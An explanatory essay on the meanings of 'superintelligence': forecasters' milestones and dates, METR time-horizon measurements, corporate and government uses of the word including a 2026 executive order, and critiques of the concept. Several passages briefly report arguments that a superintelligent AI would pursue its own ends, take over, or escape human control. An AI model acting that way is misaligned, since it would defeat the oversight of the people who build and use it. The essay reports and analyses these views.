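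The two descriptions sound almost the same, but the dates were very different. The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better than humans by 2047, and the same chance that they could do every occupation by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too. They might even manage all the occupations first, because some tasks are not part of anyone's job.

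This gap is a framing effect, in which people answer essentially the same question differently depending on how it is worded. The preceding questions may explain part of it. Before the question about full automation, respondents estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Someone who has just thought about everything a surgeon does may well be more cautious than someone considering "every task" in the abstract. The gap also appeared in an earlier survey of 352 researchers, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), where the 50% date for full automation was 122 years away, much later than the date for every task.

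The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a second framing effect. Respondents gave very different forecasts depending on whether they were asked for the year by which an event would be 50% likely, or how likely it would be by a given year. Someone with a settled opinion who names 2047 in answer to the first question should say 50% when asked about 2047 in the second. The AI Futures Project concludes that most experts have not thought much about the subject, which seems fair. The survey medians are better evidence of how researchers react to the wording of a question than of when anything will happen.

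### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. The group has largely stopped using the term "AGI" and instead forecasts a series of narrower milestones. The definitions below come from its December 2025 model.

| Milestone | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace all the human programmers at a leading AI company |
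| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Automate all AI research, with judgement about what to study that matches the best human researcher's |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Outdo the company's best researcher by twice as much as the best outdoes the median researcher |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Outdo the best humans by twice as much as they outdo the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

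The names can be misleading. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" (SAR) only has to match the best human researcher. An earlier version of the milestone was much harder to reach because it required the output of a team of such researchers, thirty times as numerous and working thirty times as fast. The project's older dates for SAR are therefore not directly comparable with its newer ones.

For the last two milestones, "virtually all cognitive tasks" means 95% of the jobs in the United States that people can do remotely. A TED-AI must be able to fully automate these jobs after three months of preparation with the resources of a large technology company. But it could do this without being better than the top experts at anything, so it might not be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Only ASI has the large margin that Bostrom requires.

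The project measures "twice as much" in standard deviations, a unit for how far someone is from the average. For the Superintelligent AI Researcher, the rule is

$$s_{AI} - s_{top} = 2\,(s_{top} - s_{median})$$

where $s$ is the number of standard deviations above the median researcher, so $s_{median}$ is 0 and the AI has to score three times as high as the best human. If the best human is one researcher in a thousand, their score is about 3.1 and the AI needs about 9.3. In a normal distribution, only about one person in a hundred billion billion is that far above the median. The rule therefore gives "greatly exceeds" an exact meaning, but no real group of people is large enough to test it against.

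The milestones could also be far apart. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave ASI a 30% chance of arriving within a year of the Automated Coder and a 60% chance within three years. That leaves a 40% chance of a longer gap, so the date forecast for automated coding is a poor estimate of when superintelligence will arrive.

### The November 2026 forecasts

The project's dates have changed several times in the past year. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The biggest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected SAR to arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. The SAR forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

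The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

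Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in their most aggressive earlier model, the chance of reaching that level by that month was less than 4%. They then projected the trend forward in several ways. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gave late 2027 for SAR. Using staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their own work gave mid-2028. The project's full model, fitted to the 1.7 figure alone, gave a median of February 2027.

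Most of these projections are for SAR, and getting from SAR to TED-AI takes a further step. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli argues that METR's evidence is irrelevant to that step. Faster AI research makes SAR more likely to come soon. But a system excellent at AI research might still need data from other fields to match the experts there, and those data could be slow to collect. A medical trial, for example, takes as long as the patients take to respond. This is a strong objection to treating the two dates as one. The AI Futures Project also described its model's conversion from research ability to general ability as very rough.

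Tadepalli also doubts that AI is speeding up research as much as the staff estimates suggest. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the newest models instead of an older one. Under his assumptions, this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

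The two sides use the word "superintelligence" differently. Tadepalli describes the TED-AI forecast as predicting superintelligence in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) uses the word for both TED-AI and SAR, and puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%. Neither milestone counts as superintelligence on the AI Futures Project's own scale. Mowshowitz warns that "different people are talking about different things", and lists other events that people date, including the point after which humans can no longer change course and a visible takeover by AI. He reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, while the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. These forecasts are not directly comparable because they are for different events.

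Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported the new forecasts under a headline about "superintelligent AI". "Superhuman" alone does not specify how many fields the AI must master or how large its lead must be. If Sentinel means something like TED-AI, it roughly agrees with the AI Futures Project. If it means something like SAR, it expects slower progress than the project does, and if it means Bostrom's superintelligence, it may well expect faster progress.

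### Metaculus questions

On the forecasting site Metaculus, users estimate the answers to questions that have written rules for deciding the outcome. One question, *Will there be a positive transition*, is about a move to a world with "radically smarter-than-human artificial intelligence". In January 2025, 400 forecasters had taken part and the community estimate was 55%. Because the outcome also has to be "positive", this figure is not simply the chance that superintelligence will arrive, and it doesn't give a date. Somebody also has to judge how much smarter counts as "radically" smarter and what counts as a good result, so two people who agree completely about the technology could still give very different answers.

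The site's questions about general AI have more exact rules. To count as "weakly general", one unified system has to meet several criteria, including these:

- It can reliably pass a Turing test of the type used for the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot competition.
- It can score as well as the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam. It must work from images of the pages, and its training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams.
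- It can play *Montezuma's Revenge*, an old video game that AI systems found unusually hard.

These rules make the outcome easier to decide, but a system could meet them and still fall far short of superintelligence. A typical university-educated person could meet each of them easily, and a team could build a system specially to pass that is good at nothing else. The limit on training data could also exclude a very capable system. A model that had solved famous open problems in mathematics would fail if it had seen ten old exams, which almost any model trained on a large part of the internet probably has.

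A second question, about "general AI", has harder criteria, including a Turing test in which the judges actively try to expose the machine. According to *Futures of Intelligence February 2026 Vol. IV* (2026), forecasters on the site then expected weakly general AI in February 2028 and general AI in July 2033. The difference in criteria accounts for the gap of more than five years, and neither date is for a machine that outperforms people.

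### METR's time horizon

Many recent forecasts rely on METR's time horizon, a measurement of current systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a human needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the agent's predicted chance of success is 50%.

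The horizon therefore measures task difficulty, not how long the AI can work unattended. Agents usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so an agent doesn't have a 50% chance at every task near its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

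The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the horizon had risen to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks and was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would reach a full working year, about 2,000 hours, in the autumn of 2028.

The growth rate is more reliable than the individual figures. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however the calculation was done. But if the human completion times were off by as much as individual people differ, the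 horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a 27-hour estimate, the true value could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

Even a perfectly measured horizon of a year would not show that a system was superintelligent. The tasks cover only a few kinds of work, and METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The human baseline is also modest, because the people METR pays have about five years of relevant experience on average and are new to the task. Their times are closer to those of a new employee than of someone who knows the project well. Succeeding at such tasks half the time is not a large lead over people either.

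Each task also has clear instructions and a result that a computer can check, while most jobs involve other people and results that are harder to judge. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the November tests included some that called for judgement. When METR had models design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is especially relevant to seeking knowledge, which often involves judging an argument that no computer can check.

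Figures from inside AI companies support this. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons estimated from METR's trend with those on real research work, both at an 80% success rate. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison shows how wrong someone can be when applying METR's measurements to ordinary work. It does not prove the measurements themselves wrong, because the work and the methods differ.

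The AI Futures Project has had trouble using the horizon even to forecast automated coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that it was unclear which horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would. The horizon's link to superintelligence is weaker still, because superintelligence covers far more than coding.

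### What to ask of a dated claim

The most useful question about any dated claim is which people the machine would have to beat, at which tasks and by how much, for the claim to come true. If the forecaster has only said "superhuman AI" or "superintelligence", readers cannot compare the date with anyone else's.

Forecasters also need to attach a probability to a date, since the 10% and 90% dates in Müller and Bostrom's survey were more than fifty years apart. They need to state the conditions they are assuming too, especially now that companies and governments are discussing a slowdown.

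How much to trust a forecast also depends on when it was made and how similar ones have turned out. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. These results are a good reason to distrust old surveys with distant dates, but they are weaker support for the earliest dates for superintelligence, since 18 months of progress on existing tests cannot show how long the later steps will take. Repeating a question in the same words helps to separate a real change of opinion from a change of definition. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* describes a panel that has begun to do this with a question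 first asked in the summer of 2025.

In November 2026, one group of forecasters gave a 35–65% chance that AI would at least match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. That is a much narrower claim than "experts predict superintelligence in 2027," which omits these details.

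## How do companies, governments and popular writers use the word?

Forecasters disagree about how capable a machine has to be to count as superintelligent, but they all use the word to mean some level of ability. In public usage, it can also refer to a consumer product, be part of a brand name or, in United States government documents since September 2026, mean any AI. Some people use it in more than one of these ways, so their readers have to work out which meaning a prediction depends on.

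### A threshold of ability

Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence have good reason to set the threshold high. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, published the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. It calls for a ban on development until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to Bostrom's 2014 definition, but "all humans" is a firmer baseline than his "humans".

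The preamble also praises AI tools, and the ban's high threshold excludes them, so someone who uses a chatbot every day can sign without contradiction. That probably helped attract signatories who agree on little else, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The disadvantage is that nobody knows how to measure whether a system has crossed the threshold, or how close it is.

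Popular books about the danger use a similar threshold. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the word for a machine much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction, and at steering events towards a goal, except in tasks where people already do about as well as possible. They argue that such a machine would pursue its own ends and that humanity could not stop it. The argument depends on the machine being able to win almost any contest with people, so it does not apply to one that is only an excellent research assistant.

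Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also uses the word for a threshold, but it is unclear where he puts it. In *Governance of Superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever described future AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI" and thought that within ten years AI might exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. In *The Intelligence Age* (2024), Altman suggested that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. In *Reflections* (January 2025), he wrote that OpenAI was beginning to aim for "superintelligence in the true sense of the word" and that he expected superintelligent tools to speed up scientific discovery enormously. He did not explain in either essay what would count as superintelligence.

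Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) blurred the distinction between intelligence and reach. It said that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, and that ChatGPT was already, "in some big sense", more powerful than any human who has ever lived. Altman pointed out that hundreds of millions of people relied on ChatGPT, so a small change to it could do a great deal of good or harm. Google's search engine had the same kind of power twenty years ago because of its reach, and few people would have called it superintelligent.

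Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave his most definite test in an August 2025 interview with the video journalist Cleo Abram. He said he would regard a system as superintelligent if it could do better AI research than OpenAI's whole research team and run the company better than he could. The test covers only two jobs, so a system could pass it and still be worse than people at teaching or diplomacy.

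There is a case for leaving the threshold for superintelligence vague. Altman argues in *The Gentle Singularity* that people will quickly take each advance for granted. If he is right, superintelligence may not seem to arrive on any particular day, and an exact threshold would be of little use to someone planning a career. It would still matter to anyone checking whether Altman's predictions have come true.

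Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently described a much more extreme machine, a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", and doubted that humanity could control it (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The number works better as emphasis than as a measurement, because intelligence tests rank people against one another and have no natural zero to multiply from. Wang was urging leaders not to hand society over to AI, and his warning applies to any machine that people cannot control.

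### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). It would also pause the development of advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the sponsors as drawing a line at one type of AI when people in industry and government were already calling for a pause.

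The bill outlaws superintelligence and also systems with certain listed "precursor" traits, which would let regulators act earlier. A ban on superintelligence alone would be hard to enforce, because prosecutors would have to prove that a system outperforms people at nearly everything. If the sponsors are right about the danger, the trial would also come too late.

The libertarian magazine Reason put the main objection in the headline of a November 2026 article, *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* A precursor is by definition less than a superintelligence, so the list will cover weaker systems. Whether it covers existing ones depends on the wording, especially for traits that come in degrees. A law that named the ability to improve AI systems and set no minimum would cover models already in use, since METR credits AI with most of the recent speed-up in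 Anthropic's research. A high minimum would exempt them, but regulators would then need a reliable way to measure the ability.

Supporters of a ban can reply that banning too early is safer than banning too late. If Arbital is right that most of the dangers would come before superintelligence, a law that applied only to superintelligence would not cover them. Sanders has called AI a "national emergency" and, as Giella reports, wants to control an "exploding and dangerous technology".

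In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), as a priority for the next Congress. Lawmakers would not need to define superintelligence for this ban, because it would restrict an activity rather than a level of ability. They would still have to decide how much help from AI counts as self-improvement, since programmers at AI companies already use AI to write code.

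### A product for everyone

Mark Zuckerberg's letter *Personal Superintelligence*, which Meta published on 30 July 2025, presents superintelligence as something that everyone will have. The letter does not define the term, but on a call with investors the same day, Zuckerberg defined it as AI that "surpasses human intelligence in every way". This definition is broader than Bostrom's "virtually all domains", but it does not require a large margin.

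Very little in the letter requires such a machine. Zuckerberg promised a personal superintelligence that "knows us deeply, understands our goals, and can help us achieve them". It would also help people create things, have adventures, be better friends and become who they want to be. He expected people to use it through devices such as glasses that pick up what the wearer sees and hears. An assistant with a good memory, a camera and access to its user's messages could do some version of all this. Meta was already selling camera glasses with a built-in assistant when the letter came out.

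Two claims in the letter describe more than an assistant. Zuckerberg wrote that Meta's AI systems had begun to improve themselves, though slowly, and that AI would make it possible to discover things nobody can imagine today. These claims are about AI research and science in general, and he did not explain why a system that helps someone be a better friend would need either ability.

He did explain why superintelligence should be personal. Unnamed rivals, he wrote, want to direct it centrally, automate all valuable work and leave humanity to live on a dole. Under Meta's plan, individuals would decide what the system works on.

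A defender could add that a list of everyday uses does not limit how capable the system is. A machine with far more insight than any human might give much better advice about a friendship than a chatbot does. This is fair, but it makes the promise hard to test, because an ordinary assistant from Meta would also fit the letter's description.

Zuckerberg's promise of a superintelligence for each person to direct also fits badly with Wang's warning, because Wang finds it hard to imagine people staying in control of one. The simplest way to reconcile them is to assume that a personal superintelligence would be much weaker than the kind Wang fears.

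Microsoft uses the word for something more modest. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (November 2025), Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the company's AI division, proposed very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. These systems would "tend towards the domain specific" and have limited autonomy. His examples were an AI companion for everyone, medical superintelligence and AI that helps develop clean energy.

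The companion sounds much like Zuckerberg's product. The medical example is a case of narrow superhuman ability. Suleyman reported that a Microsoft system had diagnosed 85% of a set of very difficult published cases, compared with about 20% for doctors. The doctors had to work without colleagues, reference books or search engines, so they scored lower than they would have in a normal hospital.

Suleyman wants these limits for safety. He doubts that anyone knows how to contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than people, so he would give up some generality and autonomy to keep humans in charge. That may well be a sensible way to build AI, but a system without the breadth is not a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Bostrom asked people who use the word in a restricted sense to name the field. "Medical superintelligence" meets that request, but "humanist superintelligence" does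 not, because "humanist" describes a purpose.

### A brand

When a company or team has "superintelligence" in its name, the word isn't a claim that anyone could check, and it doesn't imply that the group has built one. Zuckerberg grouped Meta's AI work under the name Meta Superintelligence Labs in the summer of 2025, and Suleyman's essay announced a Microsoft team with "Superintelligence" in its name.

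Companies also use the word in advertising. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a log of public statements, records that Michael Dell, whose company sells computers and data-centre equipment, headed a product post "Trusted Infrastructure for Super Intelligence" in September. A customer can't tell from the heading how capable the AI running on that equipment will be.

The best argument for such a name is that it commits people to an aim. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They announced that the company would have "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence, and argued that this would protect its work from short-term commercial pressure. The argument is weaker for a company that sells many other products, because it can keep selling them even if it never builds a superintelligence.

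### A synonym for AI: Executive Order 14434

President Donald Trump uses the word most broadly, as a name for AI in general. On 22 September 2026 he announced that official documents would call AI "super intelligence", as Walker (2026) reported in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*. He told the United Nations General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and "super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes.

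Trump signed Executive Order 14434 on 29 September. Agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents, and "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms. The law firm Wiley's summary, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), explains that the order applies only as far as the law permits. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording.

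The order gives Super Intelligence the same definition that federal law already gives artificial intelligence. That definition, in *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, covers any machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" to pursue objectives set by humans. It does not mention human performance and sets no baseline, margin or required breadth.

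For example, a program that recommends films uses records of what people have watched to model their tastes and recommend others. This makes it Super Intelligence under the order, though even a better program of this kind would not come close to Bostrom's standard.

The administration mainly argues that the old name understates what the technology can do. According to the order, as Giella quotes it, today's leading systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence" and help people achieve things in science and medicine that were previously impossible. Guy Zidkia, who runs an AI company, told her that the new name reflects where the industry is already heading.

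The complaint about "artificial" has some merit. The computer scientist John McCarthy used the term in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop, when nobody could have known what the technology would become. But "superintelligence" already had a meaning, as Croxton (2026) points out in *'Super Intelligence'*. Zidkia himself defines it as intelligence that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. If the government uses the word for every stage of AI's development, it has no separate word for AI that reaches that level.

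Agencies changed their websites at different speeds. According to Inside the Suits, the government's AI.gov site used "AI" 45 times on 2 October and did not use "Super Intelligence" at all. By 29 October the site was titled SI.gov and its text no longer included "AI". The State Department's page on a programme to protect the AI supply chain calls the programme an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times.

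Some old government web pages about AI now have "super intelligence" in their titles. A 2017 topic page from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary technical standards, is now titled *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017), though it still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. NASA's introduction to AI, first published in 2024, is now titled *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024). Anyone who searches government websites for superintelligence in Bostrom's sense will therefore find pages about ordinary machine learning, some with dates that make it look as if agencies were working on superintelligence years ago.

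The order binds only federal agencies, but in October Trump said people who still use the term "artificial intelligence" were "the enemy". Stanciuc (2026) notes in *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’* that the courts limit how much a president can pressure companies and the press. After Trump criticised the Fox News presenter Shannon Bream, Wright (2026) objected in *Trump’s Push to Rename AI Becomes a Free Speech Issue* that the campaign had taken an authoritarian turn.

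Other objections are practical. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, warns of a terminology problem for organisations whose AI rules must match federal documents. Wiley's lawyers add that federal terms may come to differ from those in state laws and international standards. They already differ in California, where Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to do the same, and wants to reserve "superintelligence" for a leading language model that has reached, or is close to, "the high bar of super intelligence".

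The legal definition could still change, though only Congress can change the statute. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a statutory definition of Super Intelligence and to consider whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. The draft goes to the president first, so the public can't tell whether it is late or just unpublished. Giella, writing eight days after the deadline, still gave the cross-reference to the existing definition as the government's meaning.

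Politicians can appear to disagree about superintelligence when they are using the word for different things. On 6 November Trump wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence". A month later Sanders again called for a ban on superintelligence. Trump was supporting the whole AI industry, including products such as spam filters, while Sanders was mainly opposing machines that do not exist yet. Someone could therefore agree with both statements without contradiction.

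### One prediction under four meanings

The truth of the prediction "By 2030, most Americans will use superintelligence to find things out" depends on which of the four meanings the speaker has in mind.

| Meaning | What would make the prediction true | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, as in the Statement on Superintelligence | Someone builds a machine that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, and most Americans get to use it | False so far, and the Sanders-Casar bill would make building it illegal |
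| Product, as in Zuckerberg's letter | Most Americans look things up with an assistant that knows them well and helps with their goals | Such assistants exist, but the letter does not specify how well they must work |
| Brand | A popular search assistant has "superintelligence" in its name | A company could make it true by renaming a product |
| Synonym for AI, as in Executive Order 14434 | Most Americans use any AI to find information | True for years, because search engines use machine learning to rank results |

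Each version also needs different evidence. Sales figures for smart glasses are relevant only to the product version. Tests of AI research ability matter mainly for the threshold version, since an assistant that finds train times doesn't need to be able to design its own successor. It is a mistake to support the prediction in one sense and draw conclusions from it in another, for example by citing the huge number of chatbot users as a sign that machines cleverer than everyone are about to take over the search for knowledge.

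## What is wrong with the term, and can it be repaired?

Anyone can avoid confusing a brand, a product and a threshold of ability by saying which one they mean. But some critics think "superintelligence" is a poor term even as Bostrom defined it in 2014. If they are right, a forecaster who quotes his definition in full may still not have made a clear claim.

Some of their objections show only that a definition leaves something out, such as which people the machine has to beat. Others, if correct, would mean that no machine could ever meet the definition, or that it makes no sense to call one mind more intelligent than another.

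### The moving human baseline

The standard for "superhuman" rises as people's tools improve, which is why Genewein and colleagues limit their imaginary experts to the technology of 2010.

A fixed date makes the comparison stable, but it can mislead anyone who wants to know how a machine compares with people working now. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reported that several AI models had probably caught up with the best human forecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems had kept improving. The test can't reuse the 2024 questions, because the answers are now known, so it relies on a statistical estimate to compare newer AI systems with the 2024 forecasters. Good Judgment says this estimate becomes less reliable every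 month.

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in defending them, but the objection is sound. Suppose the forecasters scored 70 out of 100 in 2024, an AI scores 72 today, and the same forecasters would score 75 with today's tools. The AI beats their 2024 score, but replacing them with it now would make the predictions worse. So although a fixed baseline is better for measuring progress, the decision whether to use the AI is better based on how forecasters perform today.

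A current baseline is also a problem, because people can now use AI as one of their tools. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI is not in any useful sense more intelligent than people acting with its help. If people may use the AI they are being compared with, they can always match it by copying its answers, so no AI could count as superhuman.

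The same reasoning would prove that no car is faster than a person, since a person can drive the car. A more informative comparison is between the machine alone and the machine working with a person. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in chess the person on such a team can hardly do better than defer to the computer. The person then adds nothing, which is close to what most people mean when they call a chess program superhuman.

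People also change which tasks count once machines can do them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that mastery of chess seemed a pinnacle of human intellect until machines achieved it. The computer scientist John McCarthy reputedly joked, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." Listing the tasks in advance prevents this, just as specifying a date fixes which tools the people are assumed to have.

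Chilson and Schwitzgebel also ask why humans should be the standard. Apes presumably have general intelligence even though they spell badly, and it would be unfair to judge humans by a dolphin's skills in the sea. This is a good reason not to measure every mind by human abilities. It is a weaker objection to "superintelligence", because people who use the word usually want to know what will happen when machines outperform humans.

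### Jagged capability

A system's capability is jagged if the system is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of AI systems that can solve research-level mathematics problems but have also stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Whether such a system is superhuman overall depends on how one combines its results across tasks.

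In a hypothetical test covering ten fields, human experts score 50 in every field. An AI scores 90 in nine and 30 in the tenth.

| Rule for combining the fields | AI | Experts | Is the AI superhuman? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 84 | 50 | Yes |
| Lowest score | 30 | 50 | No |
| Coverage, the share of fields in which the AI clearly beats the experts | 0.9 | Not applicable | Not if the threshold is 0.95, as in Chojecki's test |

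Other rules give different results. Under the harmonic mean, which Imas and colleagues use because it penalises weak skills, the AI scores 75 and passes. If it had scored 5 in the tenth field instead of 30, its harmonic mean would be about 33 and it would fail. Its ordinary average would drop only to 81.5, and its coverage would stay at 0.9, because coverage doesn't depend on how badly a system does in the fields where it loses.

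The number of fields also depends partly on how the organisers choose to divide them. If they split each of the nine strong fields into three, the AI would win in 27 of 28 fields. Its coverage would rise to 0.96, and it would pass Chojecki's threshold without having learned anything. Noema's *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* raises a similar problem with the definition of superhuman AI used by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, which refers to "a vast array of tasks" without specifying what counts as a task.

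The average also hides a practical problem, because few people need all ten fields equally. If a share $w$ of someone's work is in the tenth field, the AI's average on that person's work is $90 - 60w$. This is below the experts' 50 when $w$ is more than two thirds. For an office that does 80% of its work in the tenth field, the average is 42. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* models this effect for organisations, and finds that a system does worse in use than on a benchmark when an organisation relies most on the tasks the system handles worst.

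However, the rules give different answers only when the results are mixed. If the AI led in all ten fields, it would pass under the average, minimum and coverage rules. Bostrom's phrase "virtually all domains" is closer to coverage than to an average, so nine fields out of ten would probably not be enough, though he gave no figure. A definition that states its list of fields and its rule for combining them avoids most of the problem.

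Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that any system will ever lead in virtually all fields. They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", with strengths and weaknesses unlike ours, because it works so differently from a human brain. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work they build on, calls AIs that are superhuman in some areas and deficient in others "savant systems". She warns that people who expect a humanlike machine to arrive before a superintelligence may be caught off guard. In the ten-field example, the AI could become superhuman in every field by improving only in the tenth, without ever resembling a person.

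Their doubt may prove justified, but it is a prediction about machines and doesn't show that the word is flawed. A term can be clear even if nothing ever fits it, just as the idea of a two-minute mile is clear although no runner is likely to run one.

They also warn against reading too much into strange mistakes. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image-recognition program labels it wrongly. A 2019 study they cite found that such programs respond consistently to real features of the image that people can't see, which counts against some critics' view that these mistakes prove the program understands nothing. Optical illusions fool people too, but nobody concludes from them that humans lack general intelligence. So a few absurd errors would not rule out superintelligence unless they affected a whole field that people care about.

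### Is there one thing called intelligence?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's deeper objection is that "more intelligent" may have no single meaning. To rank two systems, someone would have to list every type of task, decide how much each matters and combine the results. One model might give a system a score of 3.56, but another, about as plausible, would give a very different score. They conclude that intelligence has a huge number of dimensions, and that reducing them to one involves arbitrary choices.

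Nguyen thinks this helps explain why experts disagree so strongly about the same technology. Researchers who tested GPT-4 on a wide range of tasks called it an early and incomplete form of AGI. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of machine learning, said that AI systems were not even as smart as a cat, because they were poor at planning and did not understand the world. The researchers judged breadth of performance, while LeCun judged planning and understanding of the world, so their conclusions conflict less than they seem to.

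Scott Alexander's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) makes the best case for keeping a single word. He compares intelligence to strength. Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, because he would beat her at boxing, lifting weights and almost any other test. It is much less clear whether he is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, who might win at some tests and lose at others. "Strength" is still a useful word, because the abilities it covers tend to go together.

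Human intellectual abilities are also correlated, though not perfectly. Alexander reports a correlation of 0.72 between verbal and math SAT scores, close to the 0.76 between the grip strength of a person's two hands. Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, scored 135 on an IQ test, which is high but probably lower than the scores of some professors at an ordinary university.

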